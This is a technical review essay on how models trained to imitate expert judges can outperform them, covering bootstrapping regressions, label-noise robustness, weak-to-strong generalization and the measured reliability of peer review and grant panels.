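The method succeeded most clearly in an experiment by Wiggins and Kohen, in which graduate students predicted the first-year grades of other graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. Every model predicted the grades more accurately than the judge it imitated, with an average correlation of 0.50 against 0.33 for the judges. Armstrong reports that most of the models also beat the best single judge and the judges' combined forecast, so the method did produce transcendence in this case.

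Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, compared the lens model's conditions with results from many studies. He concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions".

Two meta-analyses have since measured this effect. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. Average validity was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. The models' figure is the product of G and Re, not the result of testing the models on new cases. If ratings and outcomes both follow bell curves, these correlations mean that a judge picks the better of two random cases 69% of the time and the model 72%.

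The model's advantage was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. The experts' ratings contained more valid judgment that a linear equation misses, with an average C of 0.17 compared with 0.03 for novices. The model's advantage was also smaller when judges had to work out the cues, as a reviewer does when reading a proposal, than when they received the cues as numbers.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies that gave judges feedback, since people rarely get it in real life. The models outperformed the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07.

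| Group of tasks | Average gain in correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.07 |
| Expert judges | 0.03 |
| Novice judges | 0.12 |
| Medicine | 0.00 |
| Business | 0.02 |
| Education | 0.11 |
| Psychology | 0.14 |

The confidence interval for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with no gain. The psychology figure comes almost entirely from one study with eight student judges. Without that study, the same averaging method gives about 0.02.

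Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for measurement error in a subset of the tasks. This raised the average gain to 0.23 and made it slightly larger for experts than for novices. The uncorrected figures are the better guide to the gain from replacing a judge with an equation, because the corrected ones apply to ratings and criteria free of measurement error.

### Random weights do about as well

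Dawes at first argued, much as Goldberg did, that the method succeeds because the model extracts the valid principles that judges follow poorly. He retracted this explanation, writing "I was wrong", in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

Dawes had asked an assistant to build 10,000 linear models with random weights for each data set. The only human knowledge in these models was the choice of cues and the direction of each one, for example that higher test scores are a good sign. The table gives each method's average correlation with the criterion, using the figures Dawes published in 1979.

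| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Worth of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The judges' own weights clearly helped only in the last task. The experimenters had invented a formula for the worth of an ellipse, and the judges practised for 11 days, learning the right answer after every trial, which is feedback few professional judges get.

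Random weights work because linear equations tolerate large errors in their weights. Suppose the right formula is X + 2Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated, and a model uses 2X + Y. The model reverses the importance of the two cues, yet its scores still correlate 0.80 with the right ones. Weighting the cues equally raises the correlation to 0.95. Equal weights are also the average of all the random models, which is why they beat the typical random model in every row.

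So most of the advantage comes from applying a sensible rule consistently, and the expert's particular weights add very little. This weakens the case for imitating experts when the cues are already numerical. Anyone who can list the cues and say whether each one raises or lowers the prediction could combine them with equal weights, without collecting any expert ratings.

Experts are still needed to decide what to look for, and often to observe it. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression of survival on their codings did predict it. A model of the overall ratings would not have found the link between the codings and survival, because finding it required survival data. In Kaufmann and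 Wittmann's data, the model of the ratings did 0.01 worse than the doctors.

### What the equation misses

Judges sometimes notice things that the equation leaves out. Armstrong repeats Paul Meehl's example of the broken leg, in which a betting formula based on past races picks a horse that anyone at the track can see is lame. Armstrong adds that no researcher had found this to be a serious problem. But most studies gave the judge and the equation the same coded information, so the judges had little opportunity to notice anything the equation lacked.

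The best-known case in which the method appeared to fail involved 43 bank loan officers, who used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Goldberg later reanalysed the data and found that the officers' advantage came partly from badly specified models. Several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after he transformed them, 72% of the models beat their own officers.

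In a much larger study, the judges did slightly better than their models. Interviewers rated 26,197 Israeli conscripts, and the researchers compared the ratings with the conscripts' disciplinary records over three years. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with the records, while the ratings from models of the interviewers had a correlation of 0.216. Armstrong points out that the interviewers gave credit for independence, which one would not expect to improve discipline, and that the models applied this mistake consistently.

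A modern neural network can represent more than weighted sums, so it can learn some of the valid judgment that a linear equation leaves in C, but it can also learn mistakes that are too complicated for a linear equation to capture.

### Reviewers and grant panels

Peer review looks well suited to the method. Many journals, conferences and funders ask reviewers to score a submission on separate qualities, such as novelty and soundness, and then to give an overall score. The component scores can serve as the cues. An equation fitted to one reviewer's scores would apply that reviewer's weights consistently. An equation fitted to all the reviewers' scores would also keep a submission's outcome from depending on whether its reviewer cares mostly about novelty or mostly about soundness.

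However, the component scores are themselves judgments. Goldberg's cues were questionnaire results, which did not change with the psychologist's mood. A tired reviewer may give lower scores for novelty and soundness as well as a lower overall score, and the lower component scores then reduce the equation's result.

Suppose the overall score is the average of two component scores, each with independent noise of variance 1, and the reviewer adds further noise of variance 1 when combining them. The total noise variance is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, of which the equation removes 1. If tiredness moves both component scores by the same amount, the total is 2 and the equation removes only half. A model that takes the proposal's text as input avoids the noise in the component scores, because the text is the same every day.

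Averaging the scores of a panel's members removes some of the noise before any modelling starts. But panels are usually much smaller than Goldberg's group of 29, so averaging leaves more noise for an equation to remove.

No study in this literature tests a model of a judge against later research outcomes. None of the tasks that Kaufmann and Wittmann describe or the eleven comparisons that Armstrong collected involves scientists judging research proposals or papers. The Oregon admissions study comes closest, but its criterion was faculty opinion of students.

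Consistency might even do harm in peer review. Armstrong cites experiments in which journal reviewers were biased against new findings, especially surprising and important ones, and remarks that researchers with such findings should hope the system is unreliable. If each journal has a 70% chance of rejecting a surprising paper, independently of the others, the paper has a 66% chance of being accepted by at least one of three journals. A model that always gave the reviewers' most common verdict would reject it every time.

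### A model of one scientist's taste

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built what is in effect a bootstrapping model whose cues come from a language model, GPT-5.5. The language model scores each research proposal on six qualities, including novelty, importance and generality. To predict which of two proposals a researcher will prefer, the system computes a weighted sum of the differences between their scores. It also learns a few conditional rules for preferences that fixed weights cannot express.

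The team first fitted the weights of a population model to the verdicts of a panel of language models. The panel also had evidence from after the proposal stage, so the population model draws on more than opinions of the proposals. The system then adjusts the weights to an individual researcher, using 15 choices the researcher made between pairs of proposals.

Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made those 15 choices and ten more for testing. The score is the share of test choices the system predicted correctly, with more weight on those the researcher felt confident about.

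| Version of the system | Score |
|---|---|
| Population model, no personal adjustment | 68.0% |
| With personal weights | 67.9% |
| With personal weights and rules | 69.3% |

There were only 70 test choices in all, so the improvement from 68.0% to 69.3% amounts to about one choice. Personal feedback helped more in a version with a smaller language model, where the score rose from 53.8% to 61.3% over the 15 choices. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so their tastes did differ. But in the main test, weights that weren't based on a researcher's feedback predicted that researcher's choices about as well as personal weights did, which fits what Dawes found with random weights.

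Fan and colleagues also tested the system with 20 researchers from four fields, who used it to explore proposals. They compared it with a language model that had the researcher's history in its prompt. When the two ranked proposals differently and the researcher engaged more with one system's choice than the other's, the researcher engaged more with the personalised system's choice 68% of the time.

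Both tests use the researchers' own preferences as the criterion, so neither shows whether the system picks better proposals than they do.

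## Which mistakes a learner drops and which it copies

A regression on a few cues cannot reproduce a judge's lapses. A large neural network can memorise every label in its training data, lapses included, so it is less obvious that it could become more accurate than the people who labelled the data. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Who Said What* with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave each training image a 50% chance of a wrong label, picked the wrong digit at random, and kept the same labels throughout training. A small network trained on these labels misread 2.29% of new digits, compared with 1.01% after training on correct labels. With 80% of the labels wrong, it misread only 8.23%.

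### Random and patterned mistakes

The network learns to recognize digits well despite random labeling mistakes because those mistakes have no pattern in the input. When 80% of the labels are wrong, about 20% of the sevens are labeled 7 and about 9% are labeled as each of the other nine digits. The shape of a seven doesn't predict which wrong label it got, so the rule that best fits the labels is still to call it a 7.

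A learner cannot distinguish mistakes that follow a pattern from the truth. Suppose experts mark scans as healthy or diseased and get 30% of the labels wrong. The table shows what happens to a model that learns from unlimited labels of this kind and always gives the more probable answer.

| Which scans the experts get wrong | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| A random 30% of all scans | 70% | 100% |
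| All scans from one make of scanner (20% of the total), and a random 12.5% of the rest | 70% | 80% |
| All scans from one make of scanner (30% of the total), and no others | 70% | 70% |

The model pools similar scans, so the experts don't have to label any scan twice. If 11 similar scans have one label each, and every label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 8% of the time. With 51 scans, it is wrong about 0.1% of the time. More data therefore helps a learner drop random mistakes, but also makes it copy patterned ones more exactly.

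A model can learn the right labels even if experts err more often on some kinds of case than on others, as long as the right label keeps its majority within each kind. If experts mislabel 45% of the scans from one scanner at random, a model with enough data gets all of those scans right, but if they mislabel 55%, it gets all of them wrong. Scores on a scale have no such threshold. A model trained under a squared penalty learns the average score, so whether reviewers mark an unfashionable field down by 2 points or 8, the model marks it down by the same amount.

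### How much noise a network can take

Let p be the chance that a label is wrong and K the number of classes. If the wrong labels spread evenly, the right label is the most common one as long as

1 − p > p/(K − 1), which is the same as p < (K − 1)/K

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks trained on partly wrong labels approach the best accuracy any classifier could reach as the training data grows. This holds as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong with two classes, or fewer than 90% with ten.

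Near the threshold, they need a great deal of data. Guan and colleagues estimate how much a noisy label is worth from its mutual information with the truth, which for equally common classes is

I = ln K + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + p ln(p/(K − 1))

For ten digits, the formula gives 2.3 when the labels are correct and 0.044 when 80% of them are wrong. By this estimate, 60,000 of the noisy labels are worth about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results. In the scan example with random mistakes, the formula gives each label about an eighth of the value of a correct one.

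*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested heavier noise, adding 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one. The labels were then only about one percentage point more accurate than chance, yet a network trained on them still classified 91% of new digits correctly. To reach 90%, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them 10 to 1, and about 10,000 when the ratio was 50 to 1. Skewing the wrong labels towards particular digits made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

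The learner must also avoid memorising individual labels. Networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples first and memorise wrong labels later, so a smaller network or a shorter training run often helps. Memorising does not always make the learner fail, though. Priebe and colleagues' result also covers networks with more than enough parameters to memorise their training data.

### Mistakes that people make

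The wrong labels in these experiments depended at most on the correct answer, whereas people's mistakes depend on the particular image. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human labels for small photographs with artificially corrupted labels that had the same error rate. The human errors fell more often on misleading or ambiguous pictures, and networks memorised those errors more easily.

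Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, argue that machine learning research commonly treats all disagreement between labellers as noise. They divide a labeller's error into the difficulty of the item, the labeller's stable tendencies and the circumstances of the moment, which correspond closely to shared error, personal bias and occasion noise. Only occasion noise is reliably random. Personal bias behaves like noise if cases are assigned to labellers at random. If one harsh reviewer handles every proposal in a small field, the harshness becomes predictable from the input, and a model will learn to be harsh about that field.

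Doctors' readings of eye photographs show that occasion noise can be large. In the data that Guan and colleagues used, two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and one doctor looking again later agreed with the earlier grade only 70.7% of the time. (The team went on to model each doctor separately, so that it could give reliable doctors more weight.)

Label errors can also hold a field back for years. Programs that work out which sense of a word a sentence uses had been stuck at 79–83% accuracy for a decade. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a leading language model to relabel the standard training texts, then retrained three of the old programs without changing anything else, and their accuracy rose by several points. The programs had evidently not filtered out all the errors in their original labels, but the result does not show how many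 of those errors were systematic and how many were random ones that more data would have averaged out.

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove a systematic error. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, note that even a majority vote of human coders inherits the coders' bias. Their method corrects statistical estimates by having an expert review a random sample of cases, each selected with a known probability. This works only if the expert's labels are right, or if the expert's judgment defines the correct answer.

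### Weak-to-strong generalization

The best-known experiments on students that outperform their teachers come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They worked with models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old, and followed three steps:

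1. Train a small model on correct answers, and have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model on those labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

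If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 50%. A student that matches the small model has a PGR of zero.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models |
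| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some narrow gaps | Clear improvement, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Up by roughly 10 to 20 points |

To remedy this on the language tasks, the team added a term to the training loss that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the label. For chess, the team trained a series of increasingly large models, each on the labels of the one before. On the preference task, the student was first trained to predict the text of the responses, without seeing which ones people had preferred. Plain training recovered the least on this task, which is the closest of the three to research judgment because it also consists of predicting how people rate complex work.

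A small model's labels depend entirely on the input, so in principle a student can learn all of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fits such labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, which would give it a PGR of zero. Their students did copy some of the mistakes. On the preference task, when the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

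To isolate the effect of the type of error, the researchers ran a simpler experiment on science questions. The student was a linear classifier, and they varied only the way the labels went wrong:

- When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, the student barely improved on it.
- When the researchers flipped labels at random to reach the same error rate, the student did much better than its labels.
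- When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce, the student recovered to about that supervisor's accuracy and stopped there.

This is an experimental version of the scan example, and the last result is probably the closest to what happens with human labels. Another test made copying trivial by including the supervisor's answer in every language-task question. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

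Burns and colleagues worried that this made their main results too optimistic. Their students had no particular practice imitating small models, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are likely to be very good at predicting what people will think, so human errors may be easier to copy. If scientists' errors follow a pattern, a model that has read many reviews may need only a few labels to learn it.

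### When the student corrects its teacher

Later theory has mostly studied much simpler models, for which researchers can calculate the student's error exactly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) show that the expected difference in error between student and teacher depends on how far their predictions diverge. A student that reproduces its teacher perfectly gains nothing, so any explanation of how students surpass their teachers must include something that prevents perfect imitation.

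Stopping training early can help a student avoid copying its teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a simple image-recognition network and found that, with plentiful data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can undo the improvement. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the student's accuracy.

A shortage of labels can have the same effect. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the same linear model and training rule for teacher and student, and trained both to the end. The student still beat the teacher when the number of teacher-labelled examples was in an intermediate range. It missed much of the signal when it had too few examples, and learned the teacher's noise when it had too many. They cite a large study of language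 models by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more teacher-labelled examples also eventually eliminated the gain.

This differs from the digit experiments, where more data always helped, because the wrong labels there were drawn at random for each image. A trained teacher model has already learned some of the random errors in its own training data, and it repeats them as consistent mistakes on new examples. Training on the judgments of a panel of scientists who each make fresh mistakes is therefore more like the digit experiments than training on the output of a model that imitates the panel.

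The gains can be large under the right conditions. For one class of networks, Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's. Halving the teacher's error would then cut the student's to a quarter. They also identify conditions under which the student does not improve at all. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) gives a reason for this limit in an analysis of linear regression. The student can filter out errors caused by the teacher's high variance, but whatever the teacher's features cannot represent limits how much the student can improve.

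Misleading cues in the data can also stop a student from beating its teacher. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and then fail on a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, varied the share of these unusual cases in the teacher's training data and in the examples the teacher labelled for the student. In their theory, if the two shares are equal, the student always beats the teacher, given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than the teacher even with unlimited labels. Image experiments on four datasets followed the same pattern. When the teacher had learned from lopsided data, giving the student a more balanced set of images reduced its advantage over the teacher. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident improved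 accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

Other methods select which labels to train on. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the student's own answers on questions it appears able to answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate network to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct and keeps only those. Its results matched and sometimes exceeded those of training on the true answers. But a network can hardly learn to identify correct labels without some information about correctness, and imitation training as defined here doesn't provide any.

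### What the learner already knew

Most of these students are already pretrained. A pretrained language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text before it is given its first expert label, and it may already represent the right answer. The labels then mainly indicate which task to perform. Researchers call this eliciting knowledge, as opposed to teaching it, and *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* proves that a stronger model can outperform weaker feedback in this way.

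Suppose a model has read thousands of papers about which experiments replicate, and learns from reviewers who judge this correctly 60% of the time. If it then reaches 75%, it may have averaged out the reviewers' random mistakes, or it may have recognised the question and answered from its reading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a similar case, in which a student with 60% accuracy learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%, and treats the gain as a matter of complementary knowledge. In Cunningham's terms, part of the gain would come from better priors. He adds that the wording of a question could matter: a model asked where Venus will be on a given date might answer as people would, while one asked to continue a record of observations might follow a pattern nobody had noticed.

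Burns and colleagues found signs of elicitation in their results. On many of the seven language tasks they checked, their largest models did about as well after being given five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after full training. Five examples can hardly teach a task, so the models must already have had most of the ability. The researchers call a related problem pretraining leakage. The models' pretraining text probably included questions much like the test questions, with good human answers.

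Prior knowledge can help a student even when it doesn't include answers. In another of their experiments, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled photographs for a newer vision model that had learned from images without category labels. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Its pretraining had given it a good way of representing images, which presumably made the correct categories easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes.

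The most direct evidence comes from training without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization to train pretrained models on labels the models had generated themselves. In checking solutions to school mathematics problems, judging whether answers were truthful and predicting which responses people prefer, the method matched training on the benchmarks' correct labels and beat training on crowdsourced human labels. The method used no human judgments of the training examples, so averaging away human mistakes cannot explain the result.

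This makes it harder to conclude that imitation produced the gain when a model learns from experts and beats them. ChessFormer, which started from scratch and saw only weak players' games, is much cleaner evidence for imitation, and so are Goldberg's regressions. A study of a pretrained model should at least test the same model before it has seen any expert labels. If that model already beats the experts, they may have contributed little beyond defining the task, and their labels may even have made the model worse. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that training a strong model directly on weaker ones pulls it towards their level and degrades abilities it already had.

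## How much noise and how much signal there is in scientists' evaluations

A model trained on scientists' evaluations can avoid the random part of their mistakes, so how far it could improve on the scientists depends on how random their evaluations are. The best evidence comes from peer review of papers and grant proposals, where a few conferences and researchers have had two separate groups of reviewers judge the same work.

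### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages of agreement can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each accept 5 of 100 papers and have no accepted paper in common. They still agree on 90 papers, because both rejected them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two reviewers above, it is slightly below zero. If they instead each accept 25 papers and have 15 in common, they agree on 80 of the 100. Reviewers who each accepted 25 papers at random would agree on 62.5 on average, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47. Other ways of correcting for chance can give different values. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* uses an alternative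 to Cohen's kappa to argue that peer review is more reliable than most people think.

For scores on a scale, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. If proposals differ from one another with a variance of 1, and reviewers scatter around each proposal's level with a variance of 2, the ICC is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. This is also the correlation to expect between two reviewers' scores. The average of n reviewers is more reliable:

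ICCₙ = n·ICC / (1 + (n − 1)·ICC)

With three reviewers, 0.33 becomes 0.6.

Both statistics measure agreement, so errors that scientists share, such as a dislike of unfashionable fields, count as signal. A high ICC therefore shows that the scores contain little noise, but they could still be wrong.

### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as program chairs and analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The kappas and the chance figure for 2014 can be calculated from the counts in these papers.

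| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The number of submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but consistency hardly changed. The 2021 figures probably overstate consistency a little. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that were withdrawn after their authors saw both sets of reviews, and these count as agreements. Excluding them raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%. However, some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that seemed more favorable, which may have created some disagreement.

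The committees in these experiments made the same decision on more than three quarters of the papers, and in 2021 a paper rejected by one committee had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. The usual summary, that half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again, is accurate, but it does not mean that half of all decisions are arbitrary. The proportion is much higher among accepted papers because the conference accepts so few. If both committees had accepted a random 22.7% of the papers, the average acceptance rate in the experiment, 77% of the accepted papers would have changed.

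Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated what would have happened under a stricter or looser standard, using the committees' notes on which papers were borderline.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement on all papers | Accepted papers that would change | The same by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or spotlights | 3.1% | 5.8% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All but the weakest acceptances | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
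| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Strongest rejections as well | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The 5.8% makes the process look consistent and the 88.8% makes it look random, although both describe the same choices. The committees agreed on the very best papers only slightly more often than chance would predict. One reason may be that they chose highlights partly for their interest to a broad audience.

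The result also does not mean that each accepted paper had a 50% chance of getting in. In round numbers, of every 32 submissions, both committees accept 4, both reject 20, and they disagree on 8. Two different kinds of conference could produce this result. In one, 16 of the 32 submissions have no chance and the other 16 each have a 50% chance. In the other, 3 always get in, 4 never do, and the remaining 25 each have a 20% chance, so 3 of the 8 papers a committee accepts would get in every time.

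Some later estimates come from simulations instead. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees for ICLR, another large machine learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated committees for 2021 disagree about as often as the real ones in that year's NeurIPS experiment (23.0%). *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that a second committee would have had a 75% chance of accepting an accepted ICLR paper in 2017 and a 66% chance in 2020. These figures depend on how well the simulations represent discussions and final decisions, whereas the NeurIPS experiments included real ones.

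The broadest recent evidence, from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, including some in physics, medicine and the social sciences. Two independent sets of reviewers ranked a pair of papers in the same order 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.34.

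### Grant proposals

Funders judge research before anyone has done it, which is closer to research judgment than reviewing a finished paper is. In 1981, Cole, Cole and Simon published an experiment with 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They sent new reviewers 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals from each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics). The new reviewers' average ratings correlated with the original reviewers' at 0.60 to 0.66. When the researchers ranked the proposals in each field by both sets of ratings, a quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. With random rankings, half would have been. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the characteristics of the proposal and the applicant, and half on luck.

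Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objects that these "reversals" only restate the correlations more dramatically. He is right about the arithmetic, since with bell-shaped ratings, a correlation of 0.62 puts 29% of proposals in the top half of one set of ratings and the bottom half of the other. He also points out that NSF staff read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and in economics consulted a panel, so the experiment did not rerun the funding decisions. The ratings are still informative. With roughly four reviewers per proposal, correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 between averages imply an ICC of about 0.3 for a single reviewer.

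Later studies found similar or lower agreement. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34, and an average kappa of 0.17 in the studies that reported it. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, so the true average may be lower. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting from a dataset of 134,991 reviews. The table adds figures that Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) collected for other funders in *When zero may not be zero*.

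| Work judged | Which submissions | ICC of a single reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts, average of many studies | Varies | 0.34 |
| NSF proposals | All | 0.18–0.37 |
| Austrian Science Fund proposals | All | 0.26 |
| Norwegian proposals, four funders | All | 0.18–0.29 |
| Australian Research Council proposals | Top 78% | 0.15–0.17 |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposals | All | 0.34 |
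| NIH proposals | Funded only | 0.00 |

The zero in the last row comes from an experiment that Pier and colleagues published in 2018. They had 43 reviewers rate 25 NIH applications and found no agreement, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.14. NIH had funded all 25 applications, so most of the differences in quality were gone before the experiment began. The result therefore doesn't prove that grant review is completely arbitrary, although other writers have cited it as proof. The ICC falls when proposals differ less in quality but reviewers disagree as much as before. Erosheva and colleagues showed this effect with 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. They estimated an ICC of 0.34 for the full set and zero for the top two thirds.

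That demonstration somewhat overstates the effect, because they chose the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, whereas Pier's experiment used new reviewers. If scores are normally distributed, a rough calculation shows that choosing the best 18% by the average of three earlier reviewers should lower the ICC from 0.34 to about 0.2. That is still above the confidence interval, so the selection probably explains much of the low agreement but not all of it.

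Pier's team also watched reviewers discuss the applications in mock panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report the results as Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but it was −0.05 between panels, because each panel had converged on different scores. Scores given after discussion are therefore poor training data for a model that imitates reviewers, since three reviewers who have influenced one another no longer give three independent judgments.

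### Differences between reviewers and within one reviewer

Differences in how harsh reviewers are explain little of their disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the NeurIPS 2014 scores into three parts: 1.28 for the quality on which reviewers agreed, 0.24 for how harsh or lenient each reviewer was, and 1.27 for everything else. Hesselberg and colleagues found that adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual severity would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%.

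The rest depends on the combination of reviewer and proposal, and it has two possible sources. The first is what Hesselberg and colleagues call pattern noise, a more specific kind of personal bias. For example, one reviewer might always be hard on quantitative proposals, while a colleague is hard on qualitative ones. The second source is occasion noise, which is variation in how the same reviewer scores the same work at different times. To separate the two, reviewers would have to score the same work twice, long enough apart that they had forgotten their earlier scores. None of the experiments above did this, so they do not show how consistent an individual scientist is.

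Two findings about consistency don't show whether a reviewer would judge the same work the same way twice. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a member of Pier's team who said that reviewers were "internally consistent" but differed in how they translated weaknesses into scores. That means each reviewer's scores matched the number of weaknesses they had listed, but they might have listed different weaknesses on another day. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a study in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them, under invented names of low-status institutions. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, and the journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review. That shows inconsistency in journals, but they may have used different reviewers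 the second time, and the change of institution may also have hurt the articles. Even a journal that accepted a fifth of its submissions at random would have rejected about seven of the nine.

The distinction between occasion noise and pattern noise matters because a model of a single scientist can remove only the occasion noise. Both contributed to the disagreement among the doctors who graded eye photographs. Pattern noise may be relatively larger in judgments of research, because they leave more room for personal preference than grading a photograph does, but no measurement confirms this.

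### Honest differences over what matters

Even stable disagreement can reflect different priorities rather than error. Suppose a paper deserves 9 out of 10 for novelty and 5 for soundness, and two reviewers judge both qualities correctly. If one gives novelty 80% of the weight and the other gives soundness 80%, their overall scores will be 8.2 and 5.8. An ICC counts this gap as noise, although neither reviewer misjudged the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that such differences in weighting cause some of the inconsistency at NeurIPS, where one overall score combines quality, clarity, originality and significance.

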